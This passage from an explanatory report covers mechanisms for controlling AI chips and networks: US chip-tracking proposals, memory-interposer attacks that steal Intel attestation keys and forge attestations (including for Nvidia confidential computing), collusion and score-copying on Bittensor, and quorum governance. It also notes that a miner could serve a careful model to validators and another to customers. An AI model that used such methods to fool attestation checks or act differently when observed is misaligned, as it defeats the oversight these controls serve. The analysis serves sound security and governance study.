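Foster has said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to suspect that tracking is the first step towards remote control, at least for Foster, one of the tracking bill's leading sponsors. Congress would still have to pass his proposal, and chipmakers would have to implement it.

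### A control that buyers don't share

The bill creates a 1-of-1 quorum, in which the Commerce Department can act alone. American courts and Congress could restrain the Secretary, but no foreign state could block a decision about chips on its own territory. Nvidia would also have power over the chips, because it writes and signs the software they run. A foreign buyer would have to trust both the department and Nvidia, and US law could compel Nvidia to cooperate with the government.

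The rules could also become stricter after a country had spent billions on chips. The Secretary could add that country to the list of destinations of concern or require different mechanisms there. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes recent US policy as inconsistent. The Trump administration cancelled its predecessor's plan for worldwide chip controls in May 2025 and loosened several restrictions, while Congress tried to tighten them. Chatham House concludes that even countries aligned with the United States should be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they don't control. This argument concerns incentives and includes no evidence that allies have refused American chips over tracking, and many may have no equally good alternative.

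The June text would let the Secretary keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip that leaves the country. This would help investigators find smugglers, and Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. A separate concern is that the record would show where other countries, including allies, have AI capacity, so foreign spies would want to obtain it.

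Some of these worries are fairly easy to address. Nvidia could publish the code that responds to the servers, let buyers confirm that their chips run it, and promise that a failed check would lead to an inspection instead of a shutdown. Buyers would still have to trust Nvidia to keep that promise in later updates, unless they also had a say in them, as they might under a quorum of states.

The United States has a reason not to offer other governments a vote. The bill is meant to catch buyers and middlemen who break American rules, and Chatham House notes allegations that smugglers have used Malaysia and Singapore as routes to China. A government that profited from that trade, or found the inspections embarrassing, could use its vote to weaken the inspections. China, the main target of the controls, would have even more reason to do so.

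## Physical attacks on trusted hardware

Smugglers could defeat a timed location check by copying the chip's private key, and a state that copied a flexHEG's key could sign false reports about its training runs. Petrie's main off-switch avoids this problem because its security blocks hold only a public key, but many designs for shared control rely on a chip keeping a secret from its owner. In the autumn of 2025, two academic groups extracted such secrets from ordinary server processors with equipment that a hobbyist could afford.

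### Three ways in through the memory

A server processor's trusted execution environment encrypts data before sending it to memory modules plugged into the motherboard. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They targeted Intel's SGX, which protects parts of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer of the kind cloud customers rent).

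| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Researchers | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel processors affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
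| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, a newer type |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the researchers got | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation key | Intel attestation key; a program's private keys on AMD |

Battering RAM interferes with the signals between processor and memory, which lets an attacker reach memory locations that should be off limits. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace, and that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could get the physical access it needs. According to SecurityWeek, the same team had broken AMD's protection a year earlier with $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, which the new attack bypasses.

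The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks only observe memory traffic. They exploit a shortcut in the encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext. An observer can't read the ciphertext directly but can recognise when it repeats, and the repetitions can reveal a key while the processor is using it. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the shortcut to Intel's move from PCs to servers, when the company wanted to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

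Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues bought theirs second-hand and assembled it with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, according to a report that Schneier (2025) quotes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A burglar would struggle to get that control, but the server's owner already has it.

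Intel and AMD don't regard these physical attacks as flaws they have to fix. Intel (2025) said that it had never claimed its memory encryption could withstand physical attacks of this kind, and that it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. It kept to that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. Intel does offer an integrity mode on its newer processors that helps against tampering like that used in Battering RAM, but it doesn't claim that this mode stops an attacker who only observes.

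### What a stolen attestation key is worth

An attacker who steals an attestation key can collect secrets from everyone who relies on it. The attacker sets up an unprotected computer, uses the key to sign a statement that the computer is protected and running the agreed program, and waits for people to send their data. The signature is genuine, so the check succeeds. Encrypting the data in transit doesn't help, because the attacker holds the key that decrypts it.

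Chuang and colleagues extracted a key that Intel processors use to certify other attestation keys. SGX and TDX both depend on it, so the stolen key could be used to forge attestations for either. The machine they took it from had Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate", so installing updates would not have prevented the theft. The group also forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical software measurements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses this hardware. The forgery passed Intel's standard signature check at the highest rating. A verifier that also checked the measurements would have rejected it, but the group could just as easily have copied in the correct ones.

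Intel can revoke a stolen key, but first somebody has to notice the theft.

Chuang and colleagues' result for AMD was weaker. They took private keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine, which exposes that program's secrets but doesn't let anyone forge AMD's attestations. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described an attack that went further on EPYC Milan, an older line of AMD server processors. The attack extracted the root seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. It used only software, so AMD's exclusion of physical attacks doesn't cover it.

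In June 2026 a thief used forged attestations, but no interposer, to take about $1.7 million from Taiko, a payment network built on top of Ethereum. According to BlockSec, a security firm, someone had left the private key for signing Taiko's protected software in a public code repository. The thief used it to sign a copy running in debug mode, which doesn't keep its contents secret. Taiko's checking program didn't check for debug mode, so it accepted the thief's machine and then the thief's false records. The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* (2026) reports that Taiko stopped the network and urged users to withdraw their money. Careless key storage may be a more common danger than physical attacks, at least when about two million dollars is at stake.

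### Borrowed papers for an AI chip

Nvidia's AI chips can also produce attestations, through a feature called Confidential Computing. A customer who wants to run a private model on a rented machine checks two attestations, one from the server's main processor and one from the AI chip. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer. They tested this on a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit from the blockchain company Phala. Both applications passed Nvidia's check while running without any protection.

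A user of that chat interface would have been assured that the machine's owner couldn't read the conversation, even though the owner could have read all of it. A company that released its model's weights to any machine that passed these checks could lose the weights in the same way.

TEE.fail exploited the link between the two statements. The customer relied on the main processor to confirm which AI chip was connected to it, and that confirmation could no longer be trusted once the processor's key had leaked. The group didn't break an Nvidia chip or extract its private key, so TEE.fail isn't evidence that smugglers can fake Nvidia's location checks. An interposer of this type also couldn't be attached to an H100's memory, which is in the same package as the processor. Related leaks may expose model weights more directly. The security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that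 extracted weights by observing encrypted data.

### A hundred copies of one secret

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs programs on encrypted data so that even its validators can't see what they are processing. Chuang and colleagues found that all the validators shared a single master key, which each stored in its own enclave, Intel's term for a protected area. In the WireTap experiment, the researchers joined the network's test version with a forged attestation and received the master key. For TEE.fail, they instead extracted a node's private key from its enclave and used it to get the master key.

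In 2022, other researchers had already obtained the same secret through an unrelated bug in Intel's processors, as Secret Network disclosed at the time.

Suppose a network has 100 nodes, each with a copy of the secret, and each owner independently has a 1% chance of extracting it or letting somebody else do so. The chance that the secret gets out is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

With one node it would be 1%. Adding nodes makes this kind of network less safe because an attacker can target the weakest one.

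Suppose instead that the nodes hold shares, and recovering the secret takes 51 of the 100. One dishonest owner with an interposer gets only one share, which is useless on its own. This holds even if all 100 nodes use the same broken processor, since 51 owners would still have to attack their own machines. But the hardware would then add no protection, and the secret would depend entirely on the owners not colluding. A remotely exploitable flaw would be worse, because one attacker could attack all the nodes without the owners' help.

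Using hardware from several makers limits that damage. If 34 nodes use one maker's processors and two other makers supply 33 each, a flaw in one maker's products exposes at most 34 shares, well below the threshold of 51. If all of one maker's chips stopped working, at least 66 nodes would remain, enough to keep the network running. Raising the threshold to 68 would protect the secret even if two makers' chips exposed all their shares, but any one maker could then stop the network by disabling its own chips.

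Different manufacturers can make the same mistake. Battering RAM and TEE.fail both worked on Intel and AMD processors because the two companies had chosen similar memory encryption. A network that split its shares evenly between Intel and AMD processors would have gained very little protection against these attacks.

A stolen attestation key also makes Sybil attacks easier. If a network gives a share to any machine with a valid attestation, the thief can register 51 nonexistent machines and collect 51 shares. Intel's attestations include an identifier for each processor, so the network could allow only one node per processor. The thief would then need keys from 51 processors, which would be expensive but feasible, since each extraction takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual survey.

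Nodes that share a key would also need secure multiparty computation for ordinary use, because an interposer could capture the key if they reassembled it. This method requires the nodes to send each other much more data. *Early Thoughts on Decentralized Root-of-Trust* proposes combining it with protected hardware to manage keys, in a design that keeps working if up to a third of the nodes fail. The paper describes Phala's key service as using protected hardware but not yet multiparty computation.

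### How the networks responded

Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes, restricted membership to a list of trusted ones and replaced its master secret, although it had no evidence that anyone had stolen the old one. It then planned to admit new nodes by a governance vote. Nodes running in Microsoft's Azure cloud would not need a vote, because Microsoft can certify that a machine is in one of its data centres.

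Phala (2025) responded to WireTap by replacing SGX with TDX, which it described as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks", but TEE.fail broke TDX four weeks later. Phala's master key was less exposed than Secret Network's because only a small, closed group of "gatekeepers" held it, and nobody had joined the group since launch.

TEE.fail also affected BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could see users' pending trades and profit by trading ahead of them without being caught. Automata, a company whose software checks attestations for many other blockchain projects, accepted one of the group's forged attestations on its test network. Several of those projects also restricted who could join, but any that relied on attestation alone had no protection left.

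According to the Ritual survey, every network that published a response either already restricted who could operate a node or began to. The WireTap researchers had recommended this. The restriction is sensible, but it means someone must choose the members, which these networks had used attestation to avoid. For some of Secret Network's nodes, Microsoft's signature decides whether they are admitted.

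### Whether physical access should count

Intel and AMD can fairly reply that they sell these processors for guarded data centres. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer published in August, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave physical access out of the threat model, the list of attackers that a product is meant to withstand. A cloud customer trusts the provider not to open up the machine but doesn't trust the provider's software. One reason is that a single insider could change software quietly, whereas a technician who fits a circuit board to a running server has to get past guards and cameras, and colleagues may notice. The primer adds that AMD has begun to narrow its exclusion of physical access.

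The argument depends on the customer being able to hold the provider to account. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, an essay from the company behind BuilderNet, points out that a business renting machines from Google has a contract and can go to court. Members of an open network may know each other only by pseudonyms, and often compete for the same profits. A node's owner may well have the strongest motive to attack it, and can do so at home, because an attestation from a machine there looks the same as one from a machine at Google.

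Excluding physical attacks from the threat model makes even less sense between rival states, because the state being checked owns the building, employs the guards and can afford much better equipment than $1,000 buys. A treaty that accepted commercial attestations as proof of compliance would depend on that state not having tampered with the hardware.

The Ritual survey argues that a government could also secretly order a cloud company to tamper with the software around a protected machine, and order the chip maker to hand over the machine's keys. Its example is the national security letter, an American demand for records that comes with a gag order. The US government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. They cover only limited kinds of customer records, so a government would probably need some other legal power to demand keys, and the survey itself calls that step speculative.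 Still, if every node holds the whole secret, spreading the nodes over more countries gives more governments a chance to obtain it.

### Guards, better chips and proofs without them

Most of the work since the attacks has gone into proving where a machine is. Under Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor, and the verifier checks this alongside the usual attestation. Flashbots has a more extensive protocol that also checks the software surrounding the protected machine. Secret Network's *Secret Labs Response to TEE.fail DDR5 Vulnerability* announced Proof of Cloud, a consortium with Phala and others whose members verify the location of each other's servers. So far, this verification relies on people inspecting the machines in person. *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, proposes that organisations endorse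 machines they keep under guard.

All of these schemes move trust from the chip to whoever guards it. Flashbots acknowledges that a stolen server would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the operator revoked it, and that a corrupt operator could hand endorsed machines to an accomplice. These risks are tolerable for a commercial cloud, but under a treaty, an endorsement from the suspect state's own data centre would be worthless, so foreign inspectors would have to help guard the site.

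The alternative is to make the machine harder to open. A sealed enclosure like the flexHEG's, if anyone builds one, would keep interposers away from the memory. New processors could also use encryption that gives a different output each time it encrypts the same data. This would remove the weakness that WireTap and TEE.fail exploit, but existing processors can't get it through an update, and Chuang and colleagues say that using it for very large memories needs more research. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

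*Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust* notes that changing keys regularly shortens the time an attacker has, but an owner who has extracted one key can extract the next. Changing keys also can't protect old data that an attacker has already copied. Secret Network's *Consensus Seed Rotation* explains that when the network introduced a second master secret some years ago, new nodes received both secrets because older records still needed the original.

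If the aim is only to show that a computation was done correctly, the parties may not need a trusted chip. A zero-knowledge proof is equally convincing no matter who owns the machine that produced it, but for large AI models such proofs still take far more computing than the work they check. Giving the same job to several operators and comparing their answers takes less computing, and one honest operator is enough to reveal a discrepancy. Unlike extra copies of a secret, extra operators make the system safer. But every operator sees the data, and different chips can give slightly different answers from the same AI model, so somebody has to decide how large a difference counts as cheating.

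## Bittensor: validators who score AI work, and the few who could outvote them

Bittensor is a network that pays people to run AI models and uses a vote weighted by tokens to decide how good their work is. Validators score the work because much of it, such as writing text or generating images, has no single right answer, so comparing two machines' outputs wouldn't show who had done the job properly. Unlike the quorums proposed for AI chips, this vote has run for years with real money involved. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) gives the network's token, TAO, a market value of $3.4 billion in March 2026.

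At that time Bittensor had 128 subnets, each a market for one kind of AI work, with up to 256 participants. A subnet's owner defines the task and writes the rules for scoring it. Miners (the name comes from Bitcoin) do the task on their own machines. Validators send miners test jobs and score the results. Delegators back a validator with their tokens, which increases its voting weight and earns them a share of its income.

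About every 72 minutes the network totals the scores and pays everyone in newly created tokens. For years miners received 41%, validators and their delegators 41%, and the owner 18%. According to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, owners have been able to change the split once a week since October 2026. An owner can take up to 33% but must leave at least 33% for the miners.

### How the network settles a score

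A validator could cheat by giving a friend's miner a very high score. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* describes the rule that is supposed to prevent this. For each miner, the network finds the highest score such that validators with at least half the stake gave that score or a higher one. It then lowers any higher scores to that level.

Suppose three validators hold 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake and give a miner 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. (Each validator has a total of 1 to divide among all the miners.) Only 25% of the stake supports 0.9, but 60% supports at least 0.3, so the network cuts the 0.9 to 0.3. The miner's weighted total is

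0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.26

If the last two validators collude and both give 0.9, that score has 60% of the stake behind it, and the network cuts nothing:

0.40 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.62

The miner's pay depends on its share of the miners' combined total, so the two colluders have greatly increased its pay. The largest validator was honest but couldn't stop them.

The rule cuts high scores but doesn't raise low ones. If the 40% validator gave the miner zero instead of 0.2, the agreed ceiling would still be 0.3, but the total would fall from 0.26 to 0.18. A minority can therefore reduce a rival's pay, although it also loses some earnings by doing so, because validators earn more when they back miners that end up well paid.

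Validators also lose income when the network cuts their scores. In the first example, the validator that gave 0.9 would collect 55% of the validators' income from that miner if the network divided that income using the original scores. With the default full penalty, the 0.9 counts as 0.3 here too, and the validator collects 29%. The network averages these shares over time, with the latest round typically counting for 10%, so a sudden change of scores takes time to raise a validator's income.

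Lowering the half-of-stake threshold to 40% would let a smaller group push scores up, while raising it to 60% would let any group with more than 40% of the stake hold down honest miners' scores. In Bittensor's simulations, honest validators with less than 60% of the stake had no protection under the higher threshold, even if their miners did all the useful work.

Even at 50%, colluders may not need to start with half the stake. Bittensor simulated networks of 512 participants in which honest validators held 60%. When validators agreed closely about each miner, the honest side kept its 60% as long as its miners did 60% of the useful work. When honest opinions varied widely, its miners had to do 73%, because colluders could more easily pass off inflated scores as differences of opinion. Bittensor concedes that a group with 40% of the stake that does 30% of the useful work could gain a majority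 over time by earning slightly more than its share of new tokens each round and adding them to its stake.

### How few wallets make a majority

The protection depends on colluders holding less than half the stake, so it matters how many people it would take to reach half. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, collected 6.66 million daily records of each wallet's stake and earnings on 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. On the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. On over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together have reached a majority.

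Both researchers work at FLock.io, which runs its own decentralised AI platform and so has a commercial reason to find fault with a larger rival. But their records come from a public blockchain, so other people can check them.

The 90% figure makes the vote look more lopsided than it was, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who do the work and don't need a large stake. Among validators, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. Lui and Sun also calculate a standard index of concentration, the sum of each wallet's squared share. Its median across the subnets was 0.089, about what eleven equal wallets would produce, and six of those would form a majority.

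The paper's day-by-day figures are similarly low. Typically, 1–2% of wallets were enough for a majority, which is three to five wallets on a full subnet of 256 participants. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, but the improvement levelled off after about six months.

The number of people involved could be smaller or larger than the number of wallets, because one person may own several wallets and a validator's voting weight may come from many delegators. Delegators can move their tokens to another validator if they learn that theirs is cheating, but they might not want to, since they share its income, including any from collusion.

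Lui and Sun also argue that the network rewards wealth more than quality. For validators, stake and reward had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. For miners, performance and reward had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30. But this low correlation doesn't show that good miners went unpaid, because Lui and Sun measure performance by a miner's "trust" score, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of the miner's total that remains after high scores are cut. A miner that every validator agreed was bad would have a perfect trust score.

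### A cap on each wallet

To reduce concentration, Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile of its subnet. The network would ignore any stake above the amount that 88% of the subnet's wallets don't exceed. When they applied the cap to the old records, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%.

The calculation assumes that large holders would not move their tokens. But under a cap of 1,000 TAO per wallet, someone with 20,000 TAO could split them across twenty wallets and have them all count. The cap would bring back the Sybil attacks that voting by stake is meant to prevent.

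The paper's gentler alternatives have the same problem. One counts the square root of each wallet's stake, so 10,000 TAO would count as 100 in one wallet but as 1,000 if split evenly across a hundred wallets.

Registration fees and the limited number of places on a subnet would discourage some splitting, but probably not by someone with a lot to gain. Bittensor also already lets validators pass their stake to other keys, called child hotkeys, and TAO Daily's *Bittensor Rolls Out Major Mainnet Upgrade* describes this as the main way validators operate. Enforcing a cap on people instead of wallets would require identity checks, but Bittensor promises that participants can remain anonymous.

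### Since the redesign

Lui and Sun's data stop on 12 February 2025, the day before a major redesign called Dynamic TAO. Until then the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. The redesign gave each subnet its own token and based the division on the market instead, so a subnet whose token attracted more buyers received more TAO. Bittensor has changed the formula several times since.

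Lui and Sun expected the redesign to affect concentration and recommended a new study, but nobody appears to have published a comparable one. The newer figures are incomplete. In July 2026, nearly half of all TAO was on the root network, where holders earn income from many subnets at once, according to Bittensor's upgrade list. In September, Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* reported a company announcement that Yuma, a firm that shares its name with the consensus rule, had more than $200 million staked. That is large relative to the $3.4 billion value of all TAO in March, but it doesn't show how many wallets could outvote the others on any particular subnet.

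### Validators who copy

Even when a subnet's stake is widely spread, few of its validators may be scoring miners independently. Evaluating miners takes time and computing power, but the other validators' scores are public. Because the network rewards agreement, a validator can skip the evaluation, submit last round's agreed scores and still collect the income.

Some validators were already copying others' scores when the Opentensor Foundation, which created Bittensor, published *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024). The paper explains why copiers could earn even more than honest validators. An honest validator's scores differ a little from the consensus, and it loses income on those the network cuts. A copier avoids this loss by submitting the consensus itself.

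Copying weakens the protection against collusion even if nobody conspires. If validators with 40% of the stake copy one that has 15%, that validator's scores have 55% of the stake behind them. Validators who copy last round's consensus could also help keep a bad score in place, since their stake would support it again whether or not they had looked at the miner's work.

The foundation's remedy is a scheme called commit-reveal:

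1. The validator adds a random number to its scores and publishes a hash of the two together.
2. Once the deadline for hashes has passed, it publishes the scores and the random number.
3. The network recomputes the hash and accepts the scores if it matches.

The hash stops the validator from changing its scores later, and the random number stops others from recognising the hash of a set of scores they have seen before. A validator that copies others has to use scores from an earlier round, which may be out of date.

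To test this, the foundation simulated a copier with 5% of the stake, using less than two days of records from 30 subnets. With a long enough delay, the copier earned less per token than the median validator on 20 of them. On the other ten it stayed ahead, even with delays of about a day. Hiding the scores only helps if they change. If a subnet's best miners are the same every day, a copier using old scores will still be mostly right. The paper's proof that honest scoring pays relies on a hypothetical case in which a coin flip decides the right scores each round.

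Copying also remained more profitable than delegating on all 30 subnets. A validator that became a delegator would pay another validator's commission, 18% by default, and keep 82% of the income. No delay reduced the copier's earnings to that level. On several subnets it still earned about 95% as much per token as the median validator, without doing any evaluation. Its own delegators would have reason to leave, which might punish copying more effectively than a delay.

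Longer delays can hurt new miners. The network removes miners that score badly, and a good newcomer might lose its place before its scores become public. The foundation advised owners who increased the delay to protect newcomers for longer too.

For tasks with no correct answer, the paper suggests peer prediction, which pays validators according to how well their reports predict one another's. It also suggests slipping in occasional test cases with known answers and heavily penalising validators that fail them. The foundation did not test either idea.

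Bittensor lists a different approach, called Null Consensus, among its upcoming upgrades. Subnets that opt in would base miners' pay on the scores of the validator with the most stake and pay all validators in proportion to their stake. Validators would earn nothing extra by copying each other's scores, because their pay would no longer depend on agreement. But one validator would decide what every miner earned, and the others would be paid even if they did no evaluation.

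### Three keys above the validators

An upgrade to Bittensor's software can change the rules validators vote under, including the scoring formula and the rules for dividing income and owning subnets. Bittensor's February roadmap (2026) explains that these upgrades go through the Triumvirate, a 2-of-3 multisignature. The three key holders are developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation, and they have held their keys since early in the network's history. Any two of them can therefore overrule all the validators on all 128 subnets.

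A second group decides what goes into the blockchain. Bittensor's *Chain consensus* describes this group as an approved set of computers that produce the blocks and make them final once more than two-thirds of their votes agree. Nobody can join this set by buying TAO, and whoever has the upgrade powers can change its membership. Both groups are called "validators", but the people who score miners don't run the blockchain.

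A December 2024 page on Bittensor's governance describes another check in the earlier rules, a senate of leading validators whose majority had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals. Bittensor has since removed the senate from its software, and according to its guide *Governance*, there was no on-chain voting by mid-2026. Validators therefore had less formal say over upgrades than they did under the senate.

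The Block's *Bittensor halts network after reported security attack on wallets* (2024) reported that the core developers paused all transactions in July 2024 while they investigated a theft from several wallets. Thieves had taken about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million. An independent investigator suspected that private keys had leaked. Protos' *‘Decentralized’ AI network Bittensor halted in response to $8M hack* adds that co-founder Ala Shaabana confirmed the blockchain was in "safe mode" and that the project expected the pause to last at least 24 hours.

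The pause may well have saved other people's tokens. Protos compares it with a 2022 halt of another blockchain, BNB Chain, which kept a thief who had stolen about $600 million from moving $430 million off the network. Stolen TAO could also give a thief votes, so stopping the transfers protected the scoring too. But the developers acted within hours and without a stakeholder vote, so a few people could also have stopped the network for a worse reason.

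### Covenant AI leaves

In April 2026 the question of who controlled Bittensor became a public dispute. Covenant AI ran three prominent subnets and had built a language model with 72 billion parameters on the network. On 9 April its founder, Sam Dare, announced that it was leaving. He called Bittensor "decentralization theatre" and accused Jacob Steeves, the other co-founder, of using his position against the company. Steeves replied the next day, and The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) sets out both sides:

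| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He can't suspend payments; he sold some of his tokens in the subnets, which affects payments in the same way as anyone else's sale |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its community channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting what he considered honest criticism, and later restored the power |
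| He withdrew the subnets' infrastructure on his own authority | He wasn't sure what this meant |
| He sold large amounts of tokens at moments chosen to put pressure on the company | The sales weren't large, and came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves didn't address Dare's broader claim that Bittensor's governance was a façade, or the charge that Steeves effectively controlled the three-person group that signs upgrades.

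Bittensor's own documents support part of that charge. The February roadmap, published before the dispute, acknowledges that the foundation had kept operational control since the beginning. When Steeves stepped down as the foundation's leader in early 2026, he admitted that the blockchain wasn't fully decentralised and that the foundation still ran key computers, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search*. This doesn't establish that he personally controlled the Triumvirate, which would have required two of its keys or influence over two of the people who held them.

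His first reply is also a weaker denial than it seems. Since December 2025, a subnet's payments had depended on how much TAO people moved in and out of it, so a large holder could reduce a subnet's income by selling, without any special privilege. Steeves presents this as ordinary trading, and it may have been, but the largest investors can exert power over a subnet through ordinary trading.

Dare also had a financial stake. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports in *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* that Covenant AI sold about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, as it left. TAO's price fell 15% within two hours of the announcement.

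### What has changed since April 2026

A week after the exit, Steeves proposed a system called conviction. He argued that a gap in Bittensor's rules let an owner who walked away from a subnet still collect the owner's 18%, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade*. ("Const" is Steeves's online name.) Under his proposal, people would lock up a subnet's tokens for a long period to show commitment, and whoever had the highest resulting score could become the subnet's owner.

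Conviction went live in late May, according to Victor in *Bittensor This Week*. TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* explains that people could start building scores immediately, but that switching on takeovers still required the Triumvirate's upgrade powers. The planned takeover threshold was then 10%, but by August an upgrade had set it at 18%.

Conviction makes it harder for an owner to abandon a subnet and keep the income. It also lets a rich outsider take over a subnet from the people who built it. The history of the threshold shows that whoever signs the upgrades has the final authority, since they can decide how hard a takeover should be.

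The more important reform would put the upgrades themselves to a vote. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes a two-stage process. First, one of up to 20 approved proposers would submit a change, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve it within seven days. Then up to 32 reviewers would have a day to object, and objections could extend this period to two days. Sixteen reviewer seats would go to leading subnet owners and sixteen to the largest stakeholders, with new selections every 60 days.

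If 51% of the reviewers vote no, they cancel the change. If 75% vote yes, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise it takes effect when the time runs out. With all 32 seats filled, 17 people would have to notice a bad upgrade, understand it and vote against it within two days to stop it. Anyone who did nothing would in effect be voting for it, whereas a chip can be designed to stop when its key holders do nothing.

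The August plan gives reviewers less power than the February roadmap did. In February, a majority of either group of reviewers could have cancelled a change alone, though the details weren't final. Under the August plan, all sixteen subnet owners voting together would have exactly half the votes, one short of what they need to cancel a change. The February version also let each group replace one Triumvirate member every six months. The August plan drops that power and would require two of the three members to approve any replacement, so two members who supported each other could keep their seats indefinitely.

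The seats also go to wallets rather than people, so a stakeholder with enough TAO could spread it over several wallets and take several of the sixteen seats, much as a large holder could get around Lui and Sun's cap. This would be expensive, because each wallet would need enough TAO to rank among the top sixteen, but Bittensor's stake may be concentrated enough for someone to afford it.

None of this seems to be in force. A June draft of Bittensor's *Governance* (2026) described the system as live from 24 June, but the mid-2026 guide and the August plan both describe it as not yet deployed. No release in the upgrade list, which runs to October, introduces it. Steeves had promised it before the end of 2026. He had also wanted to hand block production to a wider group within six months, but Bittensor's documentation now gives a target of roughly a year.

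Official documents contradict BlockEden.xyz's claim in April that no central body still had the power to override the network. The same post correctly reports that the foundation transferred nine of its main code repositories to a new organisation, Latent 11. Different people therefore write some of the important software, but the holders of the three keys still decide which upgrades the blockchain accepts.

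The foundation also plans to dissolve itself. If it does so before the new voting system works, the network will still need people to hold the three keys, but they will no longer answer to the organisation that appointed them.

### Pay is not control of the model

Even if Bittensor had thousands of independent validators and no special keys, the validators would control what miners earn but not what the miners' AI models do.

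Bittensor's glossary describes a subnet validator's influence as limited to local incentives and rewards. A miner owns or rents the machine that runs its model, chooses when to turn it off, and can usually copy, replace or retrain the model. Validators can't unlock the weights or install an update. If they vote a miner's score down to zero, the miner loses its TAO income, but the model keeps running for as long as the miner pays for electricity.

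Sometimes the miner doesn't control the model either. Steeves has said that in 2023 and 2024 some of the best subnets were essentially spending their income on OpenAI credits. Validators on those subnets were scoring the output of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could change or withdraw without asking anyone at Bittensor.

Pay can still influence behaviour. If validators with most of the stake gave higher scores to models that refused dangerous requests, miners who depended on TAO would have a strong reason to run such models. The subnet's owner has even more of this influence, because the owner writes the scoring rules validators are supposed to follow. On a subnet that trains a shared model, scores could also affect the model directly if the rules admitted only the best-scoring contributions.

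But validators see only what a miner sends them. A miner who could recognise their test questions might run a careful model for the validators and a different one for paying customers. A miner who expected to make more money from misuse than from TAO, or who didn't care about money, could ignore the scores altogether, and these are the miners a safeguard against misuse would most need to stop.

The strongest action validators can take together is to submit scores that destroy the payments to a subnet's miners instead of distributing them. Bittensor calls this the traditional way of policing dishonest subnets. It works well against people who joined the network for the income, but much less well against those who can leave. When Covenant AI left, the remaining participants could not make its team continue, and conviction could only make the subnets' ownership available to someone else.

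The Triumvirate has little more control over the models than the validators do. Its upgrades can change the price of every kind of AI work on the network, and in July 2024 the core developers were able to stop every payment. But a miner's computer could have kept answering questions throughout the halt. For a vote on Bittensor to stop an AI system, something on the miner's machine would have to depend on the vote, such as a chip that needed a fresh licence from the validators. With such a chip, the miner would have good reason to worry about who held the Triumvirate's three keys.

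## Two quorums that thieves defeated, and how votes can be bought

Thieves have defeated quorums larger than Bittensor's 2-of-3. In March 2022 they took about $625 million from a system that required five of nine signatures, and in February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from one that required three of six. They didn't break the cryptography in either case. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for both thefts, so they also show how a quorum can fail against a state.

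### Ronin: five signatures from one break-in

Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money between Ronin and Ethereum through a bridge, which locks tokens on one network and issues matching tokens on the other. Each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

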